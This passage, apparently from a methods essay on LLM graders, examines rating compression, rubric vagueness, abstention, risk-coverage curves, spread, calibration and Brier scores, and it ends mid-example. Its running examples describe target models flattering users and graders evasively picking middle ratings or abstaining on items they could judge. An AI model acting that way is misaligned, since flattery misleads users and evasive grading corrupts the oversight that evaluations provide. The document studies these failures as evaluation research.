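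Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could recognize extreme drawings but held back from extreme scores. The evidence is better at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a score of 0 to 34 of the drawings that people had scored 0 and to only two that they had scored 1. It could tell the two groups apart, but it required a worse drawing than people did before giving a 0. It may have been avoiding the lowest score or reading "not recognizable as a clock" more literally than people did.

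GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that people had scored 5 and to 26 of those they had scored 4. These counts fit better with a grader that couldn't tell a 4 from a 5, as the human scorers defined them, than with one that was reluctant to give 5s. A reluctant grader would still save its few 5s for the best drawings. Zhang and colleagues take the counts as a sign of reluctance because the model was able to give a 5.

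Two changes to the prompt help test these explanations:

| GPT-5's prompt | Average error | Correct on drawings scored 0 | Correct on drawings scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without clinical wording | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The five examples for each score mostly improved GPT-5's ratings at the top of the scale, which also suggests that it had lacked a clear standard for a 5. Most of the errors at the bottom remained. Zhang and colleagues removed the clinical wording to test whether GPT-5 was rating cautiously because the judgments were medical, but its ratings got worse.

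GPT-5 made the same kinds of errors on a separate set of drawings from Thailand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid extremes when developers train them on human preferences, because human raters avoid extremes too. They did not compare models before and after that training, so this is still a guess.

Graders sometimes choose the middle rating less often than people do. In another test by Rao and Callison-Burch, graders judged chatbot replies on criteria with three levels: "No", "Somewhat" and "Yes". People chose "Somewhat" for 26.5% of their ratings, Luna for 24.6%, Gemini for 13.5% and DeepSeek for 10.3%. Averaging and rounding the people's ratings, as researchers do to get a single label, raised the share of middle labels to 32.6%. A grader compared with these labels can therefore appear to avoid the middle partly because averaging moved the human labels there.

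### Vague rubrics

The rubric can cause part of the bunching. The ELLIPSE grammar scale runs from errors "throughout" at level 1 through "many", "some" and "minimal" errors to "few or no errors" at level 5. It doesn't define how many errors count as "some" in an essay by a teenager who is learning English. The trained raters had learned what to expect from such students, but the grader models had only the rubric's text, which also described level 5 as "native-like".

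The cohesion scale is more concrete because it names things a reader can look for, such as reference words, transitional words and repetitive connections between sentences. The graders did much better on it. The four that picked a level directly, which excludes Jev Score, matched the human labels on 36% to 45% of essays for cohesion, and on 0.4% to 19% for grammar. The human raters matched each other about equally often on the two traits, at 45% and 50%.

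But the clearer descriptions mainly reduced the graders' severity. The graders rated cohesion 0.5 to 0.6 levels too low and grammar 1 to 2 levels too low. Their slopes were similar on the two traits, at 0.21 to 0.48 for cohesion and 0.24 to 0.39 for grammar. So vague wording may explain the low scores, but there is little sign that it made the graders compress the scale. Even the effect on severity is uncertain, because Rao and Callison-Burch did not rewrite either scale to see whether the ratings changed.

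The same wording can also mean different things to human raters in different settings. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same description of an "engaging" reply for two collections of conversations. The four graders rated replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the human labels on one collection, but at most 0.31 levels below on the other. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that people judged each reply against the others in its collection. A grader that sees one reply at a time can't make that comparison unless the rubric explains the standard.

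Rubrics that describe only some of the points on a scale can also cause bunching, because graders may use only the described points. Models may also give certain numbers more often whatever the rubric says. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test for this. The experimenter reverses the scale, so that 1 takes the description that 10 had, then converts the ratings back and compares them with the originals. A grader that follows the descriptions should give the same judgments in both directions. To allow for noise, the experimenter compares any difference with the variation between repeated runs on the original scale.

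### Turning probabilities into a score

A grader that always writes its most likely digit discards the probabilities it assigned to the other digits. Suppose a grader gives one transcript a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 7. It will write 5 for both, even though the means of the two distributions are 4.6 and 5.8.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether these means carry useful information. It used GPT-4o and three small open models, all now old, to judge pairs of answers where people had marked the better one. The mean identified the better answer more accurately than the most likely verdict did in 92 of 120 comparisons of the two methods.

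Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. When the models scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, the most likely digit produced ties in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. On these tied pairs, the mean was right 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. Even with scores from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely number produced ties in 20% of pairs. Using the mean instead, rounded to the nearest whole number, reduced this to 3%.

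Asking the grader to explain its reasoning before scoring can also hide small differences. Once the model has written an argument for a particular score, it puts most of the probability on that score. GPT-4o's uncertainty about a single answer, measured as the average standard deviation of its score distribution on a 0 to 1 scale, was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. When the distribution is narrow, its mean is close to the most likely score, so using the mean breaks fewer ties. When Llama's ratings were taken as means, its accuracy on one benchmark was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it. Reasoning helped some of the small models when they had to pick the better answer directly instead of scoring both.

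The method of reading the score doesn't always make much difference. Rao and Callison-Burch tried both the most likely level and the rounded average on each version of Jev's probabilities for three-level chatbot ratings. Jev Choice matched the human labels 56.2% of the time with the most likely level and 55.4% with the rounded average, while Jev Score matched them 64.6% and 66.7% of the time. The difference between the two versions was larger. Jev Choice produces its probabilities by comparing all the levels at once, while Jev Score evaluates each level's description separately. Jev Choice gave a middle rating to 11.2% of the items and Jev Score to 29.1%.

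## Is a middle rating honest uncertainty or avoidance?

Shrinkage gives a grader a good reason to move an uncertain rating toward the middle, but a 5 can also mean other things. A middle answer has at least five possible meanings:

| Meaning | Example from a sycophancy test | Clearest way to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Truly intermediate | The target half agrees with the user's false belief in every reply | A middle rating |
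| Mixed | The target corrects the user at first and later gives way | "Mixed", or a rating for each reply |
| Unknown | The grader can't tell whether the user's belief is false | "Cannot assess" |
| Not applicable | The user never states a belief, so the target has nothing to agree with | "Not applicable" |
| Unwilling to say | The grader could judge the transcript but avoids taking a side | A high or low rating |

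A program that averages the ratings treats all five as moderate sycophancy, and one that uses a cut-off of 7 treats them as no sycophancy. Suppose a grader rates 100 transcripts. It gives 20 of them a 7 or higher, gives 50 a low rating, and gives the other 30 a rating of 5 because it couldn't assess them. With the cut-off, the sycophancy rate is 20% of all the transcripts, or 29% of the 70 that the grader could assess. Even if all 70 of those ratings are right, the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on how many of the other 30 transcripts are sycophantic.

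Survey researchers have the same problem interpreting people's middle answers. Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that people who don't want to do the mental work a question demands settle for an answer that seems good enough, and a middle option is easy to settle for. In 2014, Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith asked people who had answered "neither/nor" in a survey a follow-up question. Most of them had no opinion, and had apparently chosen the midpoint to avoid saying "don't know".

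### "Neither" in a test of etiquette

The etiquette benchmark NormAd-ETI shows how two of these meanings can be confused. It has 2,615 short stories about everyday behavior in 75 countries, and a model has to classify whether the behavior was acceptable as "yes", "no" or "neither". The "neither" items pair a story with a rule from a different group of cultures. In one item, the story is about greeting a host and thanking her before leaving, and the rule is about dressing neatly. The correct answer is "neither" because the rule doesn't apply, but the prompt doesn't explain that. A model could easily treat "neither" as the label for neutral behavior.

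Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, tested seven models with different versions of the prompt. These are the averages when the prompt included the rule:

| Prompt | Chose "neither" when it was correct | Accuracy on yes and no items |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 92% |
| Permits "neither" without defining it | 66% | 89% |
| Defines "neither" | 80% | 79% |
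| Defines all three answers | 73% | 93% |

Telling the models they could answer "neither", without defining it, produced more than half of the improvement that defining it did. Defining only "neither" also led the models to overuse it. Defining all three answers kept most of the improvement and did not worsen results on the other items.

When the prompt named a country but left out the rule, no definition helped much, because the models had no way to determine whether the rule applied. With these prompts and the original wording, the models chose "neither" for only 5% of the items where it was correct.

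Singh and colleagues also split the question into two prompts, one asking only whether the rule applied and the other only whether the behavior was acceptable. The rule applied equally to the yes items and the no items, so a model's rate of "doesn't apply" answers should have been the same for both. With the rule in the prompt, the two rates were within a percentage point of each other for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For five small open models, the rate was on average 38 points higher when the behavior was unacceptable, so their "doesn't apply" partly meant "no".

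A short written rationale reduced this gap from 56 to 15 points for Gemma 4, one of the small models, although the two runs also used different software. A researcher who adds a "not applicable" option to a rubric can run the same check on items where people agree the criterion applies.

### Tests for abstention and evasion

A middle or empty answer is calibrated abstention if the grader would probably have got the item wrong, and evasion if it could have judged the item correctly. Both definitions depend on what the grader would have answered otherwise, so a researcher can test for either by changing the options and asking again.

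A simple check is to compare the grader's 5s with several human ratings of the same transcripts, which requires no new ratings from the grader. If people disagree about a transcript, the grader's uncertainty is understandable. If they agree on 5, the grader is probably right. If they agree on 9, the grader either missed something or avoided giving a high rating.

The researcher can also add "cannot assess" and "not applicable" as options and have the grader rate everything again. Middle ratings that move to one of the new options probably weren't measurements of sycophancy. Those that stay in the middle could reflect intermediate sycophancy or could still be evasive.

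To distinguish uncertainty from avoidance, the researcher can remove the middle rating and make the grader choose a side, for example by asking whether the transcript belongs above or below the cut-off. On items where people clearly favor one side, high accuracy suggests that the grader was avoiding a choice, while accuracy near 50% suggests that it was uncertain. The researcher has to leave intermediate items out of this test because neither side is correct for them.

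Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested the effect of adding and removing an "Unknown" option on logic problems. Three models, including GPT-5.4-nano, read some premises and judged whether a conclusion was true or false. All 1,000 problems had a definite answer. When the experimenters added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and the share of correct answers fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. When the experimenters removed the option and repeated the problems the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% of them right.

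The models' 66% accuracy on the problems they abstained from suggests that most of the abstentions were honest, although Ling and colleagues conclude that the models were able to answer and that their abstention was a bias. If a model either knows an answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right, it would get 66% right by knowing 32% of the answers and guessing the other 68%. By that estimate, about a third of the abstentions were evasion and two thirds were honest. The 66% was also well below the models' 79.4% accuracy on the full set, so they tended to abstain on the harder problems.

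Having the option available still strongly affected the models' answers. When the experimenters replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's output described using "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". But adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice exam questions made little difference. A researcher who adds "cannot assess" to a rubric should therefore expect some graders to use it on items they could have rated.

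When asked why they had abstained, the models could answer either that the problem was beyond them or that it had no solution. They gave the second explanation at least 94.6% of the time, though every problem had a solution. The follow-up question that worked for Sturgis, Roberts and Smith is therefore less useful with a language model.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows whether a grader abstains on the right items. Coverage is the share of items the grader rates, and risk is the share of those ratings that are wrong.

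Suppose a grader labels ten transcripts as sycophantic or not sycophantic and gives its confidence in each label. Three labels are wrong. In order from most to least confident, they are the sixth, ninth and tenth. The researcher can now calculate the risk if the grader had abstained on its least confident labels:

| Labels kept | Coverage | Wrong labels | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 3 | 30% |
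| Eight most confident | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Five most confident | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The curve plots risk against coverage. Here risk falls as coverage falls, so the grader's confidence is a useful guide to its errors. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, risk would stay at about 30% at every level of coverage. An evasive grader can do worse. If it abstained on two transcripts it would have labeled correctly, three of the remaining eight labels would be wrong, a risk of 37.5%. Its abstention rate would be 20%, the same as that of a grader that abstained on its two least confident labels and had a risk of 12.5%.

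In Ling and colleagues' averages, the models had a coverage of 100% and a risk of about 21% without the "Unknown" option, and a coverage of about 65% and a risk of about 9% with it. Random abstention would have left the risk at about 21%, so the models' abstentions were informative. They were also excessive, because the models abstained on about 35% of the problems, when abstaining only on the 21% or so they would have gotten wrong would have removed every error.

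How much coverage to give up depends on how harmful a wrong rating is. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating this in the prompt as a scoring rule. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average by answering, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this rule on short factual questions with 12 versions of four small open models. With *t* at 0.75, the models abstained 20% of the time. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the abstention rate (−0.8 percentage points), when it should have increased it. Without the line, the same increase in *t* lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

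Much of this abstention was reasonable, because the models got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer. The problem is that their abstention depended on the format and not on the penalty for wrong answers. Larger models may do better. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as *t* rose, but at *t* = 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

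A researcher can collect the model's confidence and apply the cut-off afterwards, which avoids relying on the model to follow the rule. Coverage then can't rise as the cut-off rises. But the confidence figures have to be adjusted using questions with known answers, and the adjustment may not work on new material. When Moon adjusted them on one set of questions and used them on another, the method did worse at a cut-off of 0.75 than giving the model an "I abstain" option.

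### Do graders abstain on the right items?

The models in those two experiments were answering questions, not grading. Evidence about graders is thinner, and it points in both directions.

The best evidence of sensible abstention comes from FED-Dialogue, a set of chatbot conversations that Rao and Callison-Burch included in their comparison of graders. One criterion was whether the chatbot could recover from its errors. Five crowd workers had rated each conversation and could answer "N/A". They did so in 29 of 125 ratings, usually noting that the chatbot hadn't made an error. Jev Choice, the grader that gives a probability for each permitted answer, had a similar option, "Cannot assess / not applicable":

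| Workers who answered "N/A" | Conversations | Jev Choice abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 |
| One | 8 | 7 |
| Two or more | 7 | 7 |

Jev Choice gave more probability to its equivalent of "N/A" when more workers chose that answer, with a Spearman correlation of 0.62. With only 25 conversations, the 95% interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The result also covers only one criterion, and it mainly shows that the grader could detect when a question didn't apply. It is weaker evidence on whether the grader could detect when its own answer was likely to be wrong.

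Jev Choice rated the other eight conversations "No", disagreeing with the human labels on all eight. Those labels excluded "N/A" answers, so they probably came mostly from workers who had noticed an error. If so, the workers were judging how well the chatbot recovered from that error, while the grader was judging a general statement about the chatbot.

The wording of the option may matter too. In tests with yes-or-no criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch offered graders a "cannot assess" option and told them to use it rarely, and none used it. They caution that those tests also differed in material and scale.

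The prompt for the ordinary language models also discouraged middle ratings. It included instructions not to "default to middle options out of uncertainty" and to choose the lower-quality level if an answer contradicted itself and neither side dominated. These instructions may partly explain why these graders chose "Somewhat" less often than people did, but they can't fully explain it, because Jev Choice did the same without them. The rule about contradictions also decides mixed cases in advance, so a target that wavers gets a worse rating because of the prompt.

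*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found much less sign of useful abstention. Nine graders labeled 19,000 short answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Ten physicians labeled the same answers, with at least two assigned to each. The physicians abstained more on harder questions, with a median rate of 2.7% on the easiest group and 13.7% on the hardest.

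The two graders that agreed most closely with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. A single physician compared with the other nine averaged 0.709. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B abstained most, at 6.4% and 4.2%, and agreed least with the physicians. Qwen3-4B even abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

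The best graders may have been following their instructions rather than being overconfident. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the majority on about 12% of the answers and flagged none of them for review. However, the instructions said to abstain only for lack of medical expertise, and the prompt told the graders that they were medical experts. The physicians had more reason to abstain, because most of those who co-wrote the paper work in neurology departments and the questions came from flashcards for a general medical exam.

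The physicians also agreed poorly on which questions were hard, so the comparison by difficulty is less certain. Philipp and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from abstention rates whether abstaining would have caught the graders' errors, and they recommend risk-coverage curves for that. To draw the curve for graders that never abstain, a researcher would need another measure of confidence, such as answer probabilities or agreement between repeated ratings.

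### Leaving out neutral answers

Researchers who get many neutral answers often drop them and analyze the rest. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can change a result, though it covers models' values and not their grading. The paper ranks 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in two ways for each of 24 models. The first ranking is based on which of two values the model said mattered more. The second is based on what the model chose to do in 3,000 dilemmas, where each choice favored some values over others. The paper then measures how well the two rankings match.

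In some versions of the test, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". In those versions, between 48.2% and 100% of a model's answers to the direct questions were neutral. Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral answers out of the rankings.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both parts, and about 0.7 when neutral answers were allowed for the direct questions only. When neutral answers were allowed in both parts, the correlations for many models dropped to around zero or below. Across the 16 models with a capability score, the link between this correlation and general capability also changed, from −0.20 to 0.58 and then to −0.04.

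Dropping neutral answers to the direct questions probably helped by removing weak preferences. But if a model gives a neutral answer to 95% of 3,000 dilemmas, dropping those answers leaves only 150 choices for ranking 16 values, and those may not be typical of the rest. The same models can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on where the researcher allows a neutral answer. Mahajan and colleagues recommend including neutral answers in the analysis.

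Keeping only the neutral rate can also mislead. A model that often declines to choose between social groups can still be biased when it does choose, although some researchers treat such a model as unbiased. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model read a toxic statement and said whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made it. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model chose men more often than women by 84.8 percentage points. When it could also answer "Prefer not to answer", it did so 48.0% of the time, but the gap in its remaining answers grew to 99.8 points.

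The gap didn't always grow. On BBQ, a test of stereotypes, the same model chose the neutral option 98.0% of the time, and the gap in its remaining answers fell from 23.0 to 10.6 points. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral rate is an unreliable measure of bias. But declining was the best available answer rather than an evasion, because the questions gave no information that could justify choosing either group.

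### Three models and one middle label

Graders can also disagree about what a middle label covers. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) labels company executives' answers to financial analysts' questions as "direct", "intermediate" if they give related information but sidestep the question, or "fully evasive". Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash labeled the answers independently and disagreed on 3,645 (16.1%). For each disputed answer, those two models and GPT-5.2 then each chose the better of the two labels.

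GPT-5.2 picked "intermediate" for 56.7% of the disputed answers. Opus 4.5 picked "direct" for 53.3%, and Gemini picked "fully evasive" for 23.5%, more often than either other model did. Part of the difference may come from Opus and Gemini favoring their own earlier labels, since each had proposed one of the two options.

A separate set of 1,000 human-labeled answers gives a better idea of which models were right. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 75.4 on direct answers, compared with 82.4 for Opus and 84.6 for Gemini. F1 falls when a model misses direct answers or labels other answers as direct. All three models scored between 91.0 and 91.5 on fully evasive answers. This pattern would fit a model that labels too many direct answers as intermediate, so at least some of GPT-5.2's middle labels were probably mistakes rather than careful judgment.

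Two human annotators also disagreed mostly over the middle label, "intermediate", which was involved in 10 of their 11 disagreements on 100 answers. Ma and colleagues take this as confirmation that it is the most ambiguous category. But any one-level disagreement on a three-level scale has to involve the middle, so the result mostly shows that the annotators rarely disagreed by two levels.

### Contested questions

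On moral and political questions, a middle answer may be the right one. Someone asked whether it is acceptable to break a promise can reasonably reply that it depends on the promise. Mahajan and colleagues accept "depends" as a valid position on a complex dilemma, even though they can't use it in a ranking. If a researcher forces a grader to choose a side on such a question, the answer may reflect the format more than the grader's judgment.

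Questions about how a target behaved are different, even when the topic is political. Suppose a user argues for stricter gun laws and the target model drops its earlier objections. To rate sycophancy, the grader has to judge whether the target changed its position to please the user, which doesn't require a view on gun laws. Giving a 5 because the topic is sensitive is evasion. The researcher can test for this by rewriting the transcript twice, once so that the user argues for looser gun laws and once so that the argument is about something uncontroversial, like the best way to store bread. If only the bread version gets a rating away from the middle, the topic was probably the reason for the 5.

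A midpoint can also be an average that matches nobody's opinion. If half of a panel rates an answer 2 and the other half rates it 8, the mean is 5. Whether a grader that gives a 5 scores better than one that gives an 8 depends on how the researcher measures error. The 5 is three points from every panel member's rating, while the 8 is zero points from half of the ratings and six from the rest, so the average distance is 3 for both. The average squared distance is 9 for the 5 and 18 for the 8. Squared error therefore favors the midpoint, as it would for the Thai bar exam answer that examiners marked 1, 7 and 8.

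For questions like this, the researcher can ask the grader to estimate what share of people would give each rating, then compare the estimate with the panel's actual ratings. An estimate of half 2s and half 8s describes the disagreement, while the panel's ratings would show an estimate of mostly 5s to be wrong.

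## Does a wider spread carry more information?

Ratings can be spread out because the grader detects real differences between items, exaggerates them, or makes large errors. The standard deviation can't distinguish these causes, but a simple model shows how they differ.

### Three graders

Suppose the true quality of the items has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 0 is also the midpoint of the rating scale. The grader perceives true quality plus some error, then multiplies the result by a fixed number *a*:

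rating = *a* × (true quality + error)

The error has a standard deviation of *s* and is unrelated to true quality. It covers everything that makes the grader misjudge an item, including mistakes it repeats on every run. A large *a* stretches the ratings away from the midpoint, and a small *a* compresses them.

The spread of the ratings is *a* × √(1 + *s*²), and their correlation with true quality is 1/√(1 + *s*²). The correlation doesn't depend on *a*, because multiplying every rating by the same positive number doesn't change the items' order or the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

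Here are three graders, assuming that quality and errors both follow normal distributions:

| Grader | *a* | *s* | Spread | Correlation with true quality | Ratings above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.4% |
| Noisy | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Stretched | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.68 | 0.89 | 19% |

A researcher who selects for wide spread will choose the stretched grader, even though its ratings carry no more information than the compressed grader's. Multiplying the compressed grader's ratings by 3 would make them just as good as the stretched grader's. Graders A and B in the example table differ in much the same way.

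If the stretched grader isn't available, a researcher who selects on spread will choose the noisy grader over the compressed one, even though the noisy grader is worse at ranking items. Given two random items, the compressed grader rates the better one higher 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the noisy grader.

The last column uses a cut-off of 1.5. The true rate is 6.7%, so the stretched grader flags nearly three times as many items as it should, and the compressed grader misses almost all the items that are truly above 1.5. Setting a separate cut-off for each grader would remove this difference. If each grader flagged its own top 6.7% of items, about 65% of the items that the compressed or stretched grader flagged would truly be above 1.5, compared with about 43% for the noisy grader.

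Compression loses information if the grader has to answer in whole numbers. Suppose one point on the scale equals one standard deviation of true quality. After rounding, the compressed grader gives the same rating to 46% of pairs, and its correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.79. The stretched grader gives the same rating to only 17% of pairs, and its correlation falls only to 0.88. The wider spread does carry more information in this case, though the compressed grader is still better than the noisy one, whose correlation falls to 0.69. A finer scale would recover much of the loss if the grader used the extra values.

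### A stretched grader in practice

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had business experts rate six models' answers to 413 questions about executive decisions, then had DeepSeek V4 Pro grade the same answers. On a rubric from 1 to 5, the experts' averages for the six models ran from 3.04 to 4.14, and DeepSeek's ran from 2.72 to 4.54. Both put the models in the same order and had an overall average of 3.65, but DeepSeek's ratings look stretched, with differences between models about 1.7 times as large as in the experts' ratings. A rubric score of 3 is part of the benchmark's definition of a solved question, and the weakest model's average was just above 3 in the experts' ratings but below it in DeepSeek's.

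DeepSeek also agreed with individual experts better than the experts agreed with each other. When Arnal and colleagues ranked the models on each question by rubric score, the rank correlation was 0.48 between DeepSeek and an expert, and 0.35 between two experts. Stretching the scores can't change a ranking, so it can't explain this gap, although Arnal and colleagues call the gap an artifact of DeepSeek's more variable scores. DeepSeek's ratings may contain less error than one expert's. If raters' errors are independent, the correlation between two raters is the product of their correlations with true quality, so a grader that is less noisy than an expert will agree with experts better than they agree with each other. The wider spread could still have helped a little by breaking ties.

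Even so, DeepSeek exaggerates the differences between answers, so its ratings can be a good guide to which answer is better but not to how much better it is.

### When spread is a good guide

Selecting on spread works if the candidates differ mainly in how strongly they respond to real differences between items, while their errors stay the same size. In that case the rating is *b* × true quality + error, where *b* is the grader's sensitivity. With an error standard deviation of 0.5:

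| Sensitivity *b* | Spread | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 1.58 | 0.95 |

The grader with the widest spread could also be the best one if a researcher compares versions of one prompt and one version helps the grader distinguish better answers from worse ones. In the anchor experiment described earlier, for example, adding a reference answer roughly doubled the gap between the ratings of known right and known wrong answers. But a researcher who sees only the ratings can't tell whether a wider spread comes from sensitivity, stretching or error.

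Dividing the spread by the noise helps show whether a wider spread carries more information. As with Judgemark's F-statistic, stretching the scores leaves this ratio unchanged, while greater sensitivity increases it. Evidence for using the ratio comes from research on benchmarks. Model developers often train small models on several datasets to predict which dataset would be best for a larger model. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how often a benchmark ranked pairs of datasets the same way with small models as with larger ones. They defined signal as the largest gap between two models' scores, and noise as the variation in a model's score near the end of its training, both relative to the average score. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the rankings matched, but neither signal nor noise alone tracked it.

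A benchmark can reach a good ratio through low noise or wide spread. *DataDecide* (2025), which studies the same kind of prediction, found the general-knowledge test MMLU useful because it had little noise, and the science test ARC Easy useful because it spread the datasets widely. Judging benchmarks by spread alone would undervalue tests like MMLU, and judging graders that way could undervalue consistent ones for the same reason.

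Noise can account for a large part of a grader's spread. In Yagubyan's repeated scoring of answers to 29 questions, 44.7% of the variance in two OpenAI models' scores was run-to-run noise. This noise made the spread about a third wider. Averaging several ratings of each item before measuring the spread can reduce this effect.

Yagubyan attributes the other 55.3% to real differences in quality, but repeated runs can't show that, because a grader can make the same mistake every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives an extreme example. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, and Qwen 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average of nine people's scores were only 0.275 and 0.340.

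The scores of any two people had an average correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among the people doesn't explain these low correlations. If we take the people's average score as true quality, a correlation of 0.34 means the variance of Qwen's error was more than seven times that of true quality. Almost all of this error was the same on every run, so both graders would have looked excellent if judged by the ratio of spread to run-to-run noise. Only a comparison with people or known answers can reveal errors like these.

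### Sharpness and calibration

Statisticians have studied a similar problem in weather forecasting, where a forecaster can seem well informed by making very definite forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give the rule "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". Calibration is the statistical match between forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes.

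Calibrated forecasts that are sharp, meaning each covers a narrow range of outcomes, have to be more spread out from one day to the next. Gneiting and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 10,000 days. Each day's outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the center also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster knows each day's center, while a "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run pattern and so forecasts an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41 every day.

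The ideal and climatological forecasters both pass a standard calibration check, in which about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution. But the range that should contain 90% of outcomes is 3.29 wide for the ideal forecaster and 4.65 for the climatological one, whose forecast never changes. The climatological forecaster is like a grader that gives every transcript the average rating, which is unbiased but can't be used to identify the worse transcripts.

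The check can also miss distorted forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues simulated two forecasters whose individual forecasts were distorted in ways that canceled out over time, and the check gave almost the same results for them. So the rule depends on how strictly one defines calibration. They conjectured that, with a strict enough definition, the sharpest calibrated forecaster would be the ideal one. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) still described a strong form of this conjecture as an open question.

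*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives a version of the principle that holds for autocalibrated forecasts. A forecaster is autocalibrated if the outcomes on all occasions with the same forecast follow the forecast distribution. Among autocalibrated forecasters, the sharpest has the smallest average loss, a measure of error.

For a grader, the matching requirement is that the items it rates 8 should have an average true quality of 8. None of the three graders in the model meets it, but a researcher with enough human ratings can rescale them until they do. By the shrinkage formula, the right value of *a* is 1/(1 + *s*²):

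| Grader | Spread before | Spread after | Correlation | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Noisy | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Stretched | 1.68 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

After calibration, each grader's spread equals its correlation with true quality, so the grader with the widest spread is also the most informative. The compressed and stretched graders become equally good, both with *a* = 0.8.

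That value also minimizes squared error when *s* is 0.5, and it gives a spread of 0.89, below the true spread of 1. A researcher who expects a good grader's ratings to vary as much as the items do will therefore reject some of the most accurate graders. The reduced spread does affect threshold rates, however. With a cut-off of 1.5, the calibrated grader rates 4.7% of items above it, while the true figure is 6.7%. The best ratings of individual items therefore don't give the best estimate of the rate, which needs a separate correction.

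Some researchers compare the spread of forecasts or ratings with an outside reference. *Radar Maxima* (2025), which tests forecasts of heavy rain, divides the standard deviation of the forecasts by that of the observations. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use human raters as the reference for graders. They estimate each item's quality from the ratings, measure the gap in estimated quality between the highest-rated and lowest-rated items, and compare a grader's gap with the human one. They point out that a gap of 1.5 could be too small, too large or about right, depending on the human gap.

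Such a comparison can reveal severe stretching or compression, but it doesn't show how much information a grader's ratings carry. If the noisy grader's ratings all moved about 29% closer to the midpoint, their spread would match the true spread of 1. The grader would also flag the correct share of items, 6.7%, but more than half of them would be the wrong items.

### The Brier score

When a grader gives a probability that a behavior occurred, the Brier score measures calibration and information together. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The score splits into three parts:

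Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate reliability and resolution, the researcher groups the items by the probability the grader gave. Reliability is the average squared difference between that probability and the actual frequency of the behavior in each group. A low value is better, unlike with the reliability of repeated ratings. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when the grader separates items that show the behavior from items that don't. Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the overall frequency, so it depends only on the items.

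Suppose 40 of 100 transcripts are sycophantic, so uncertainty is 0.24. Four graders give these probabilities:

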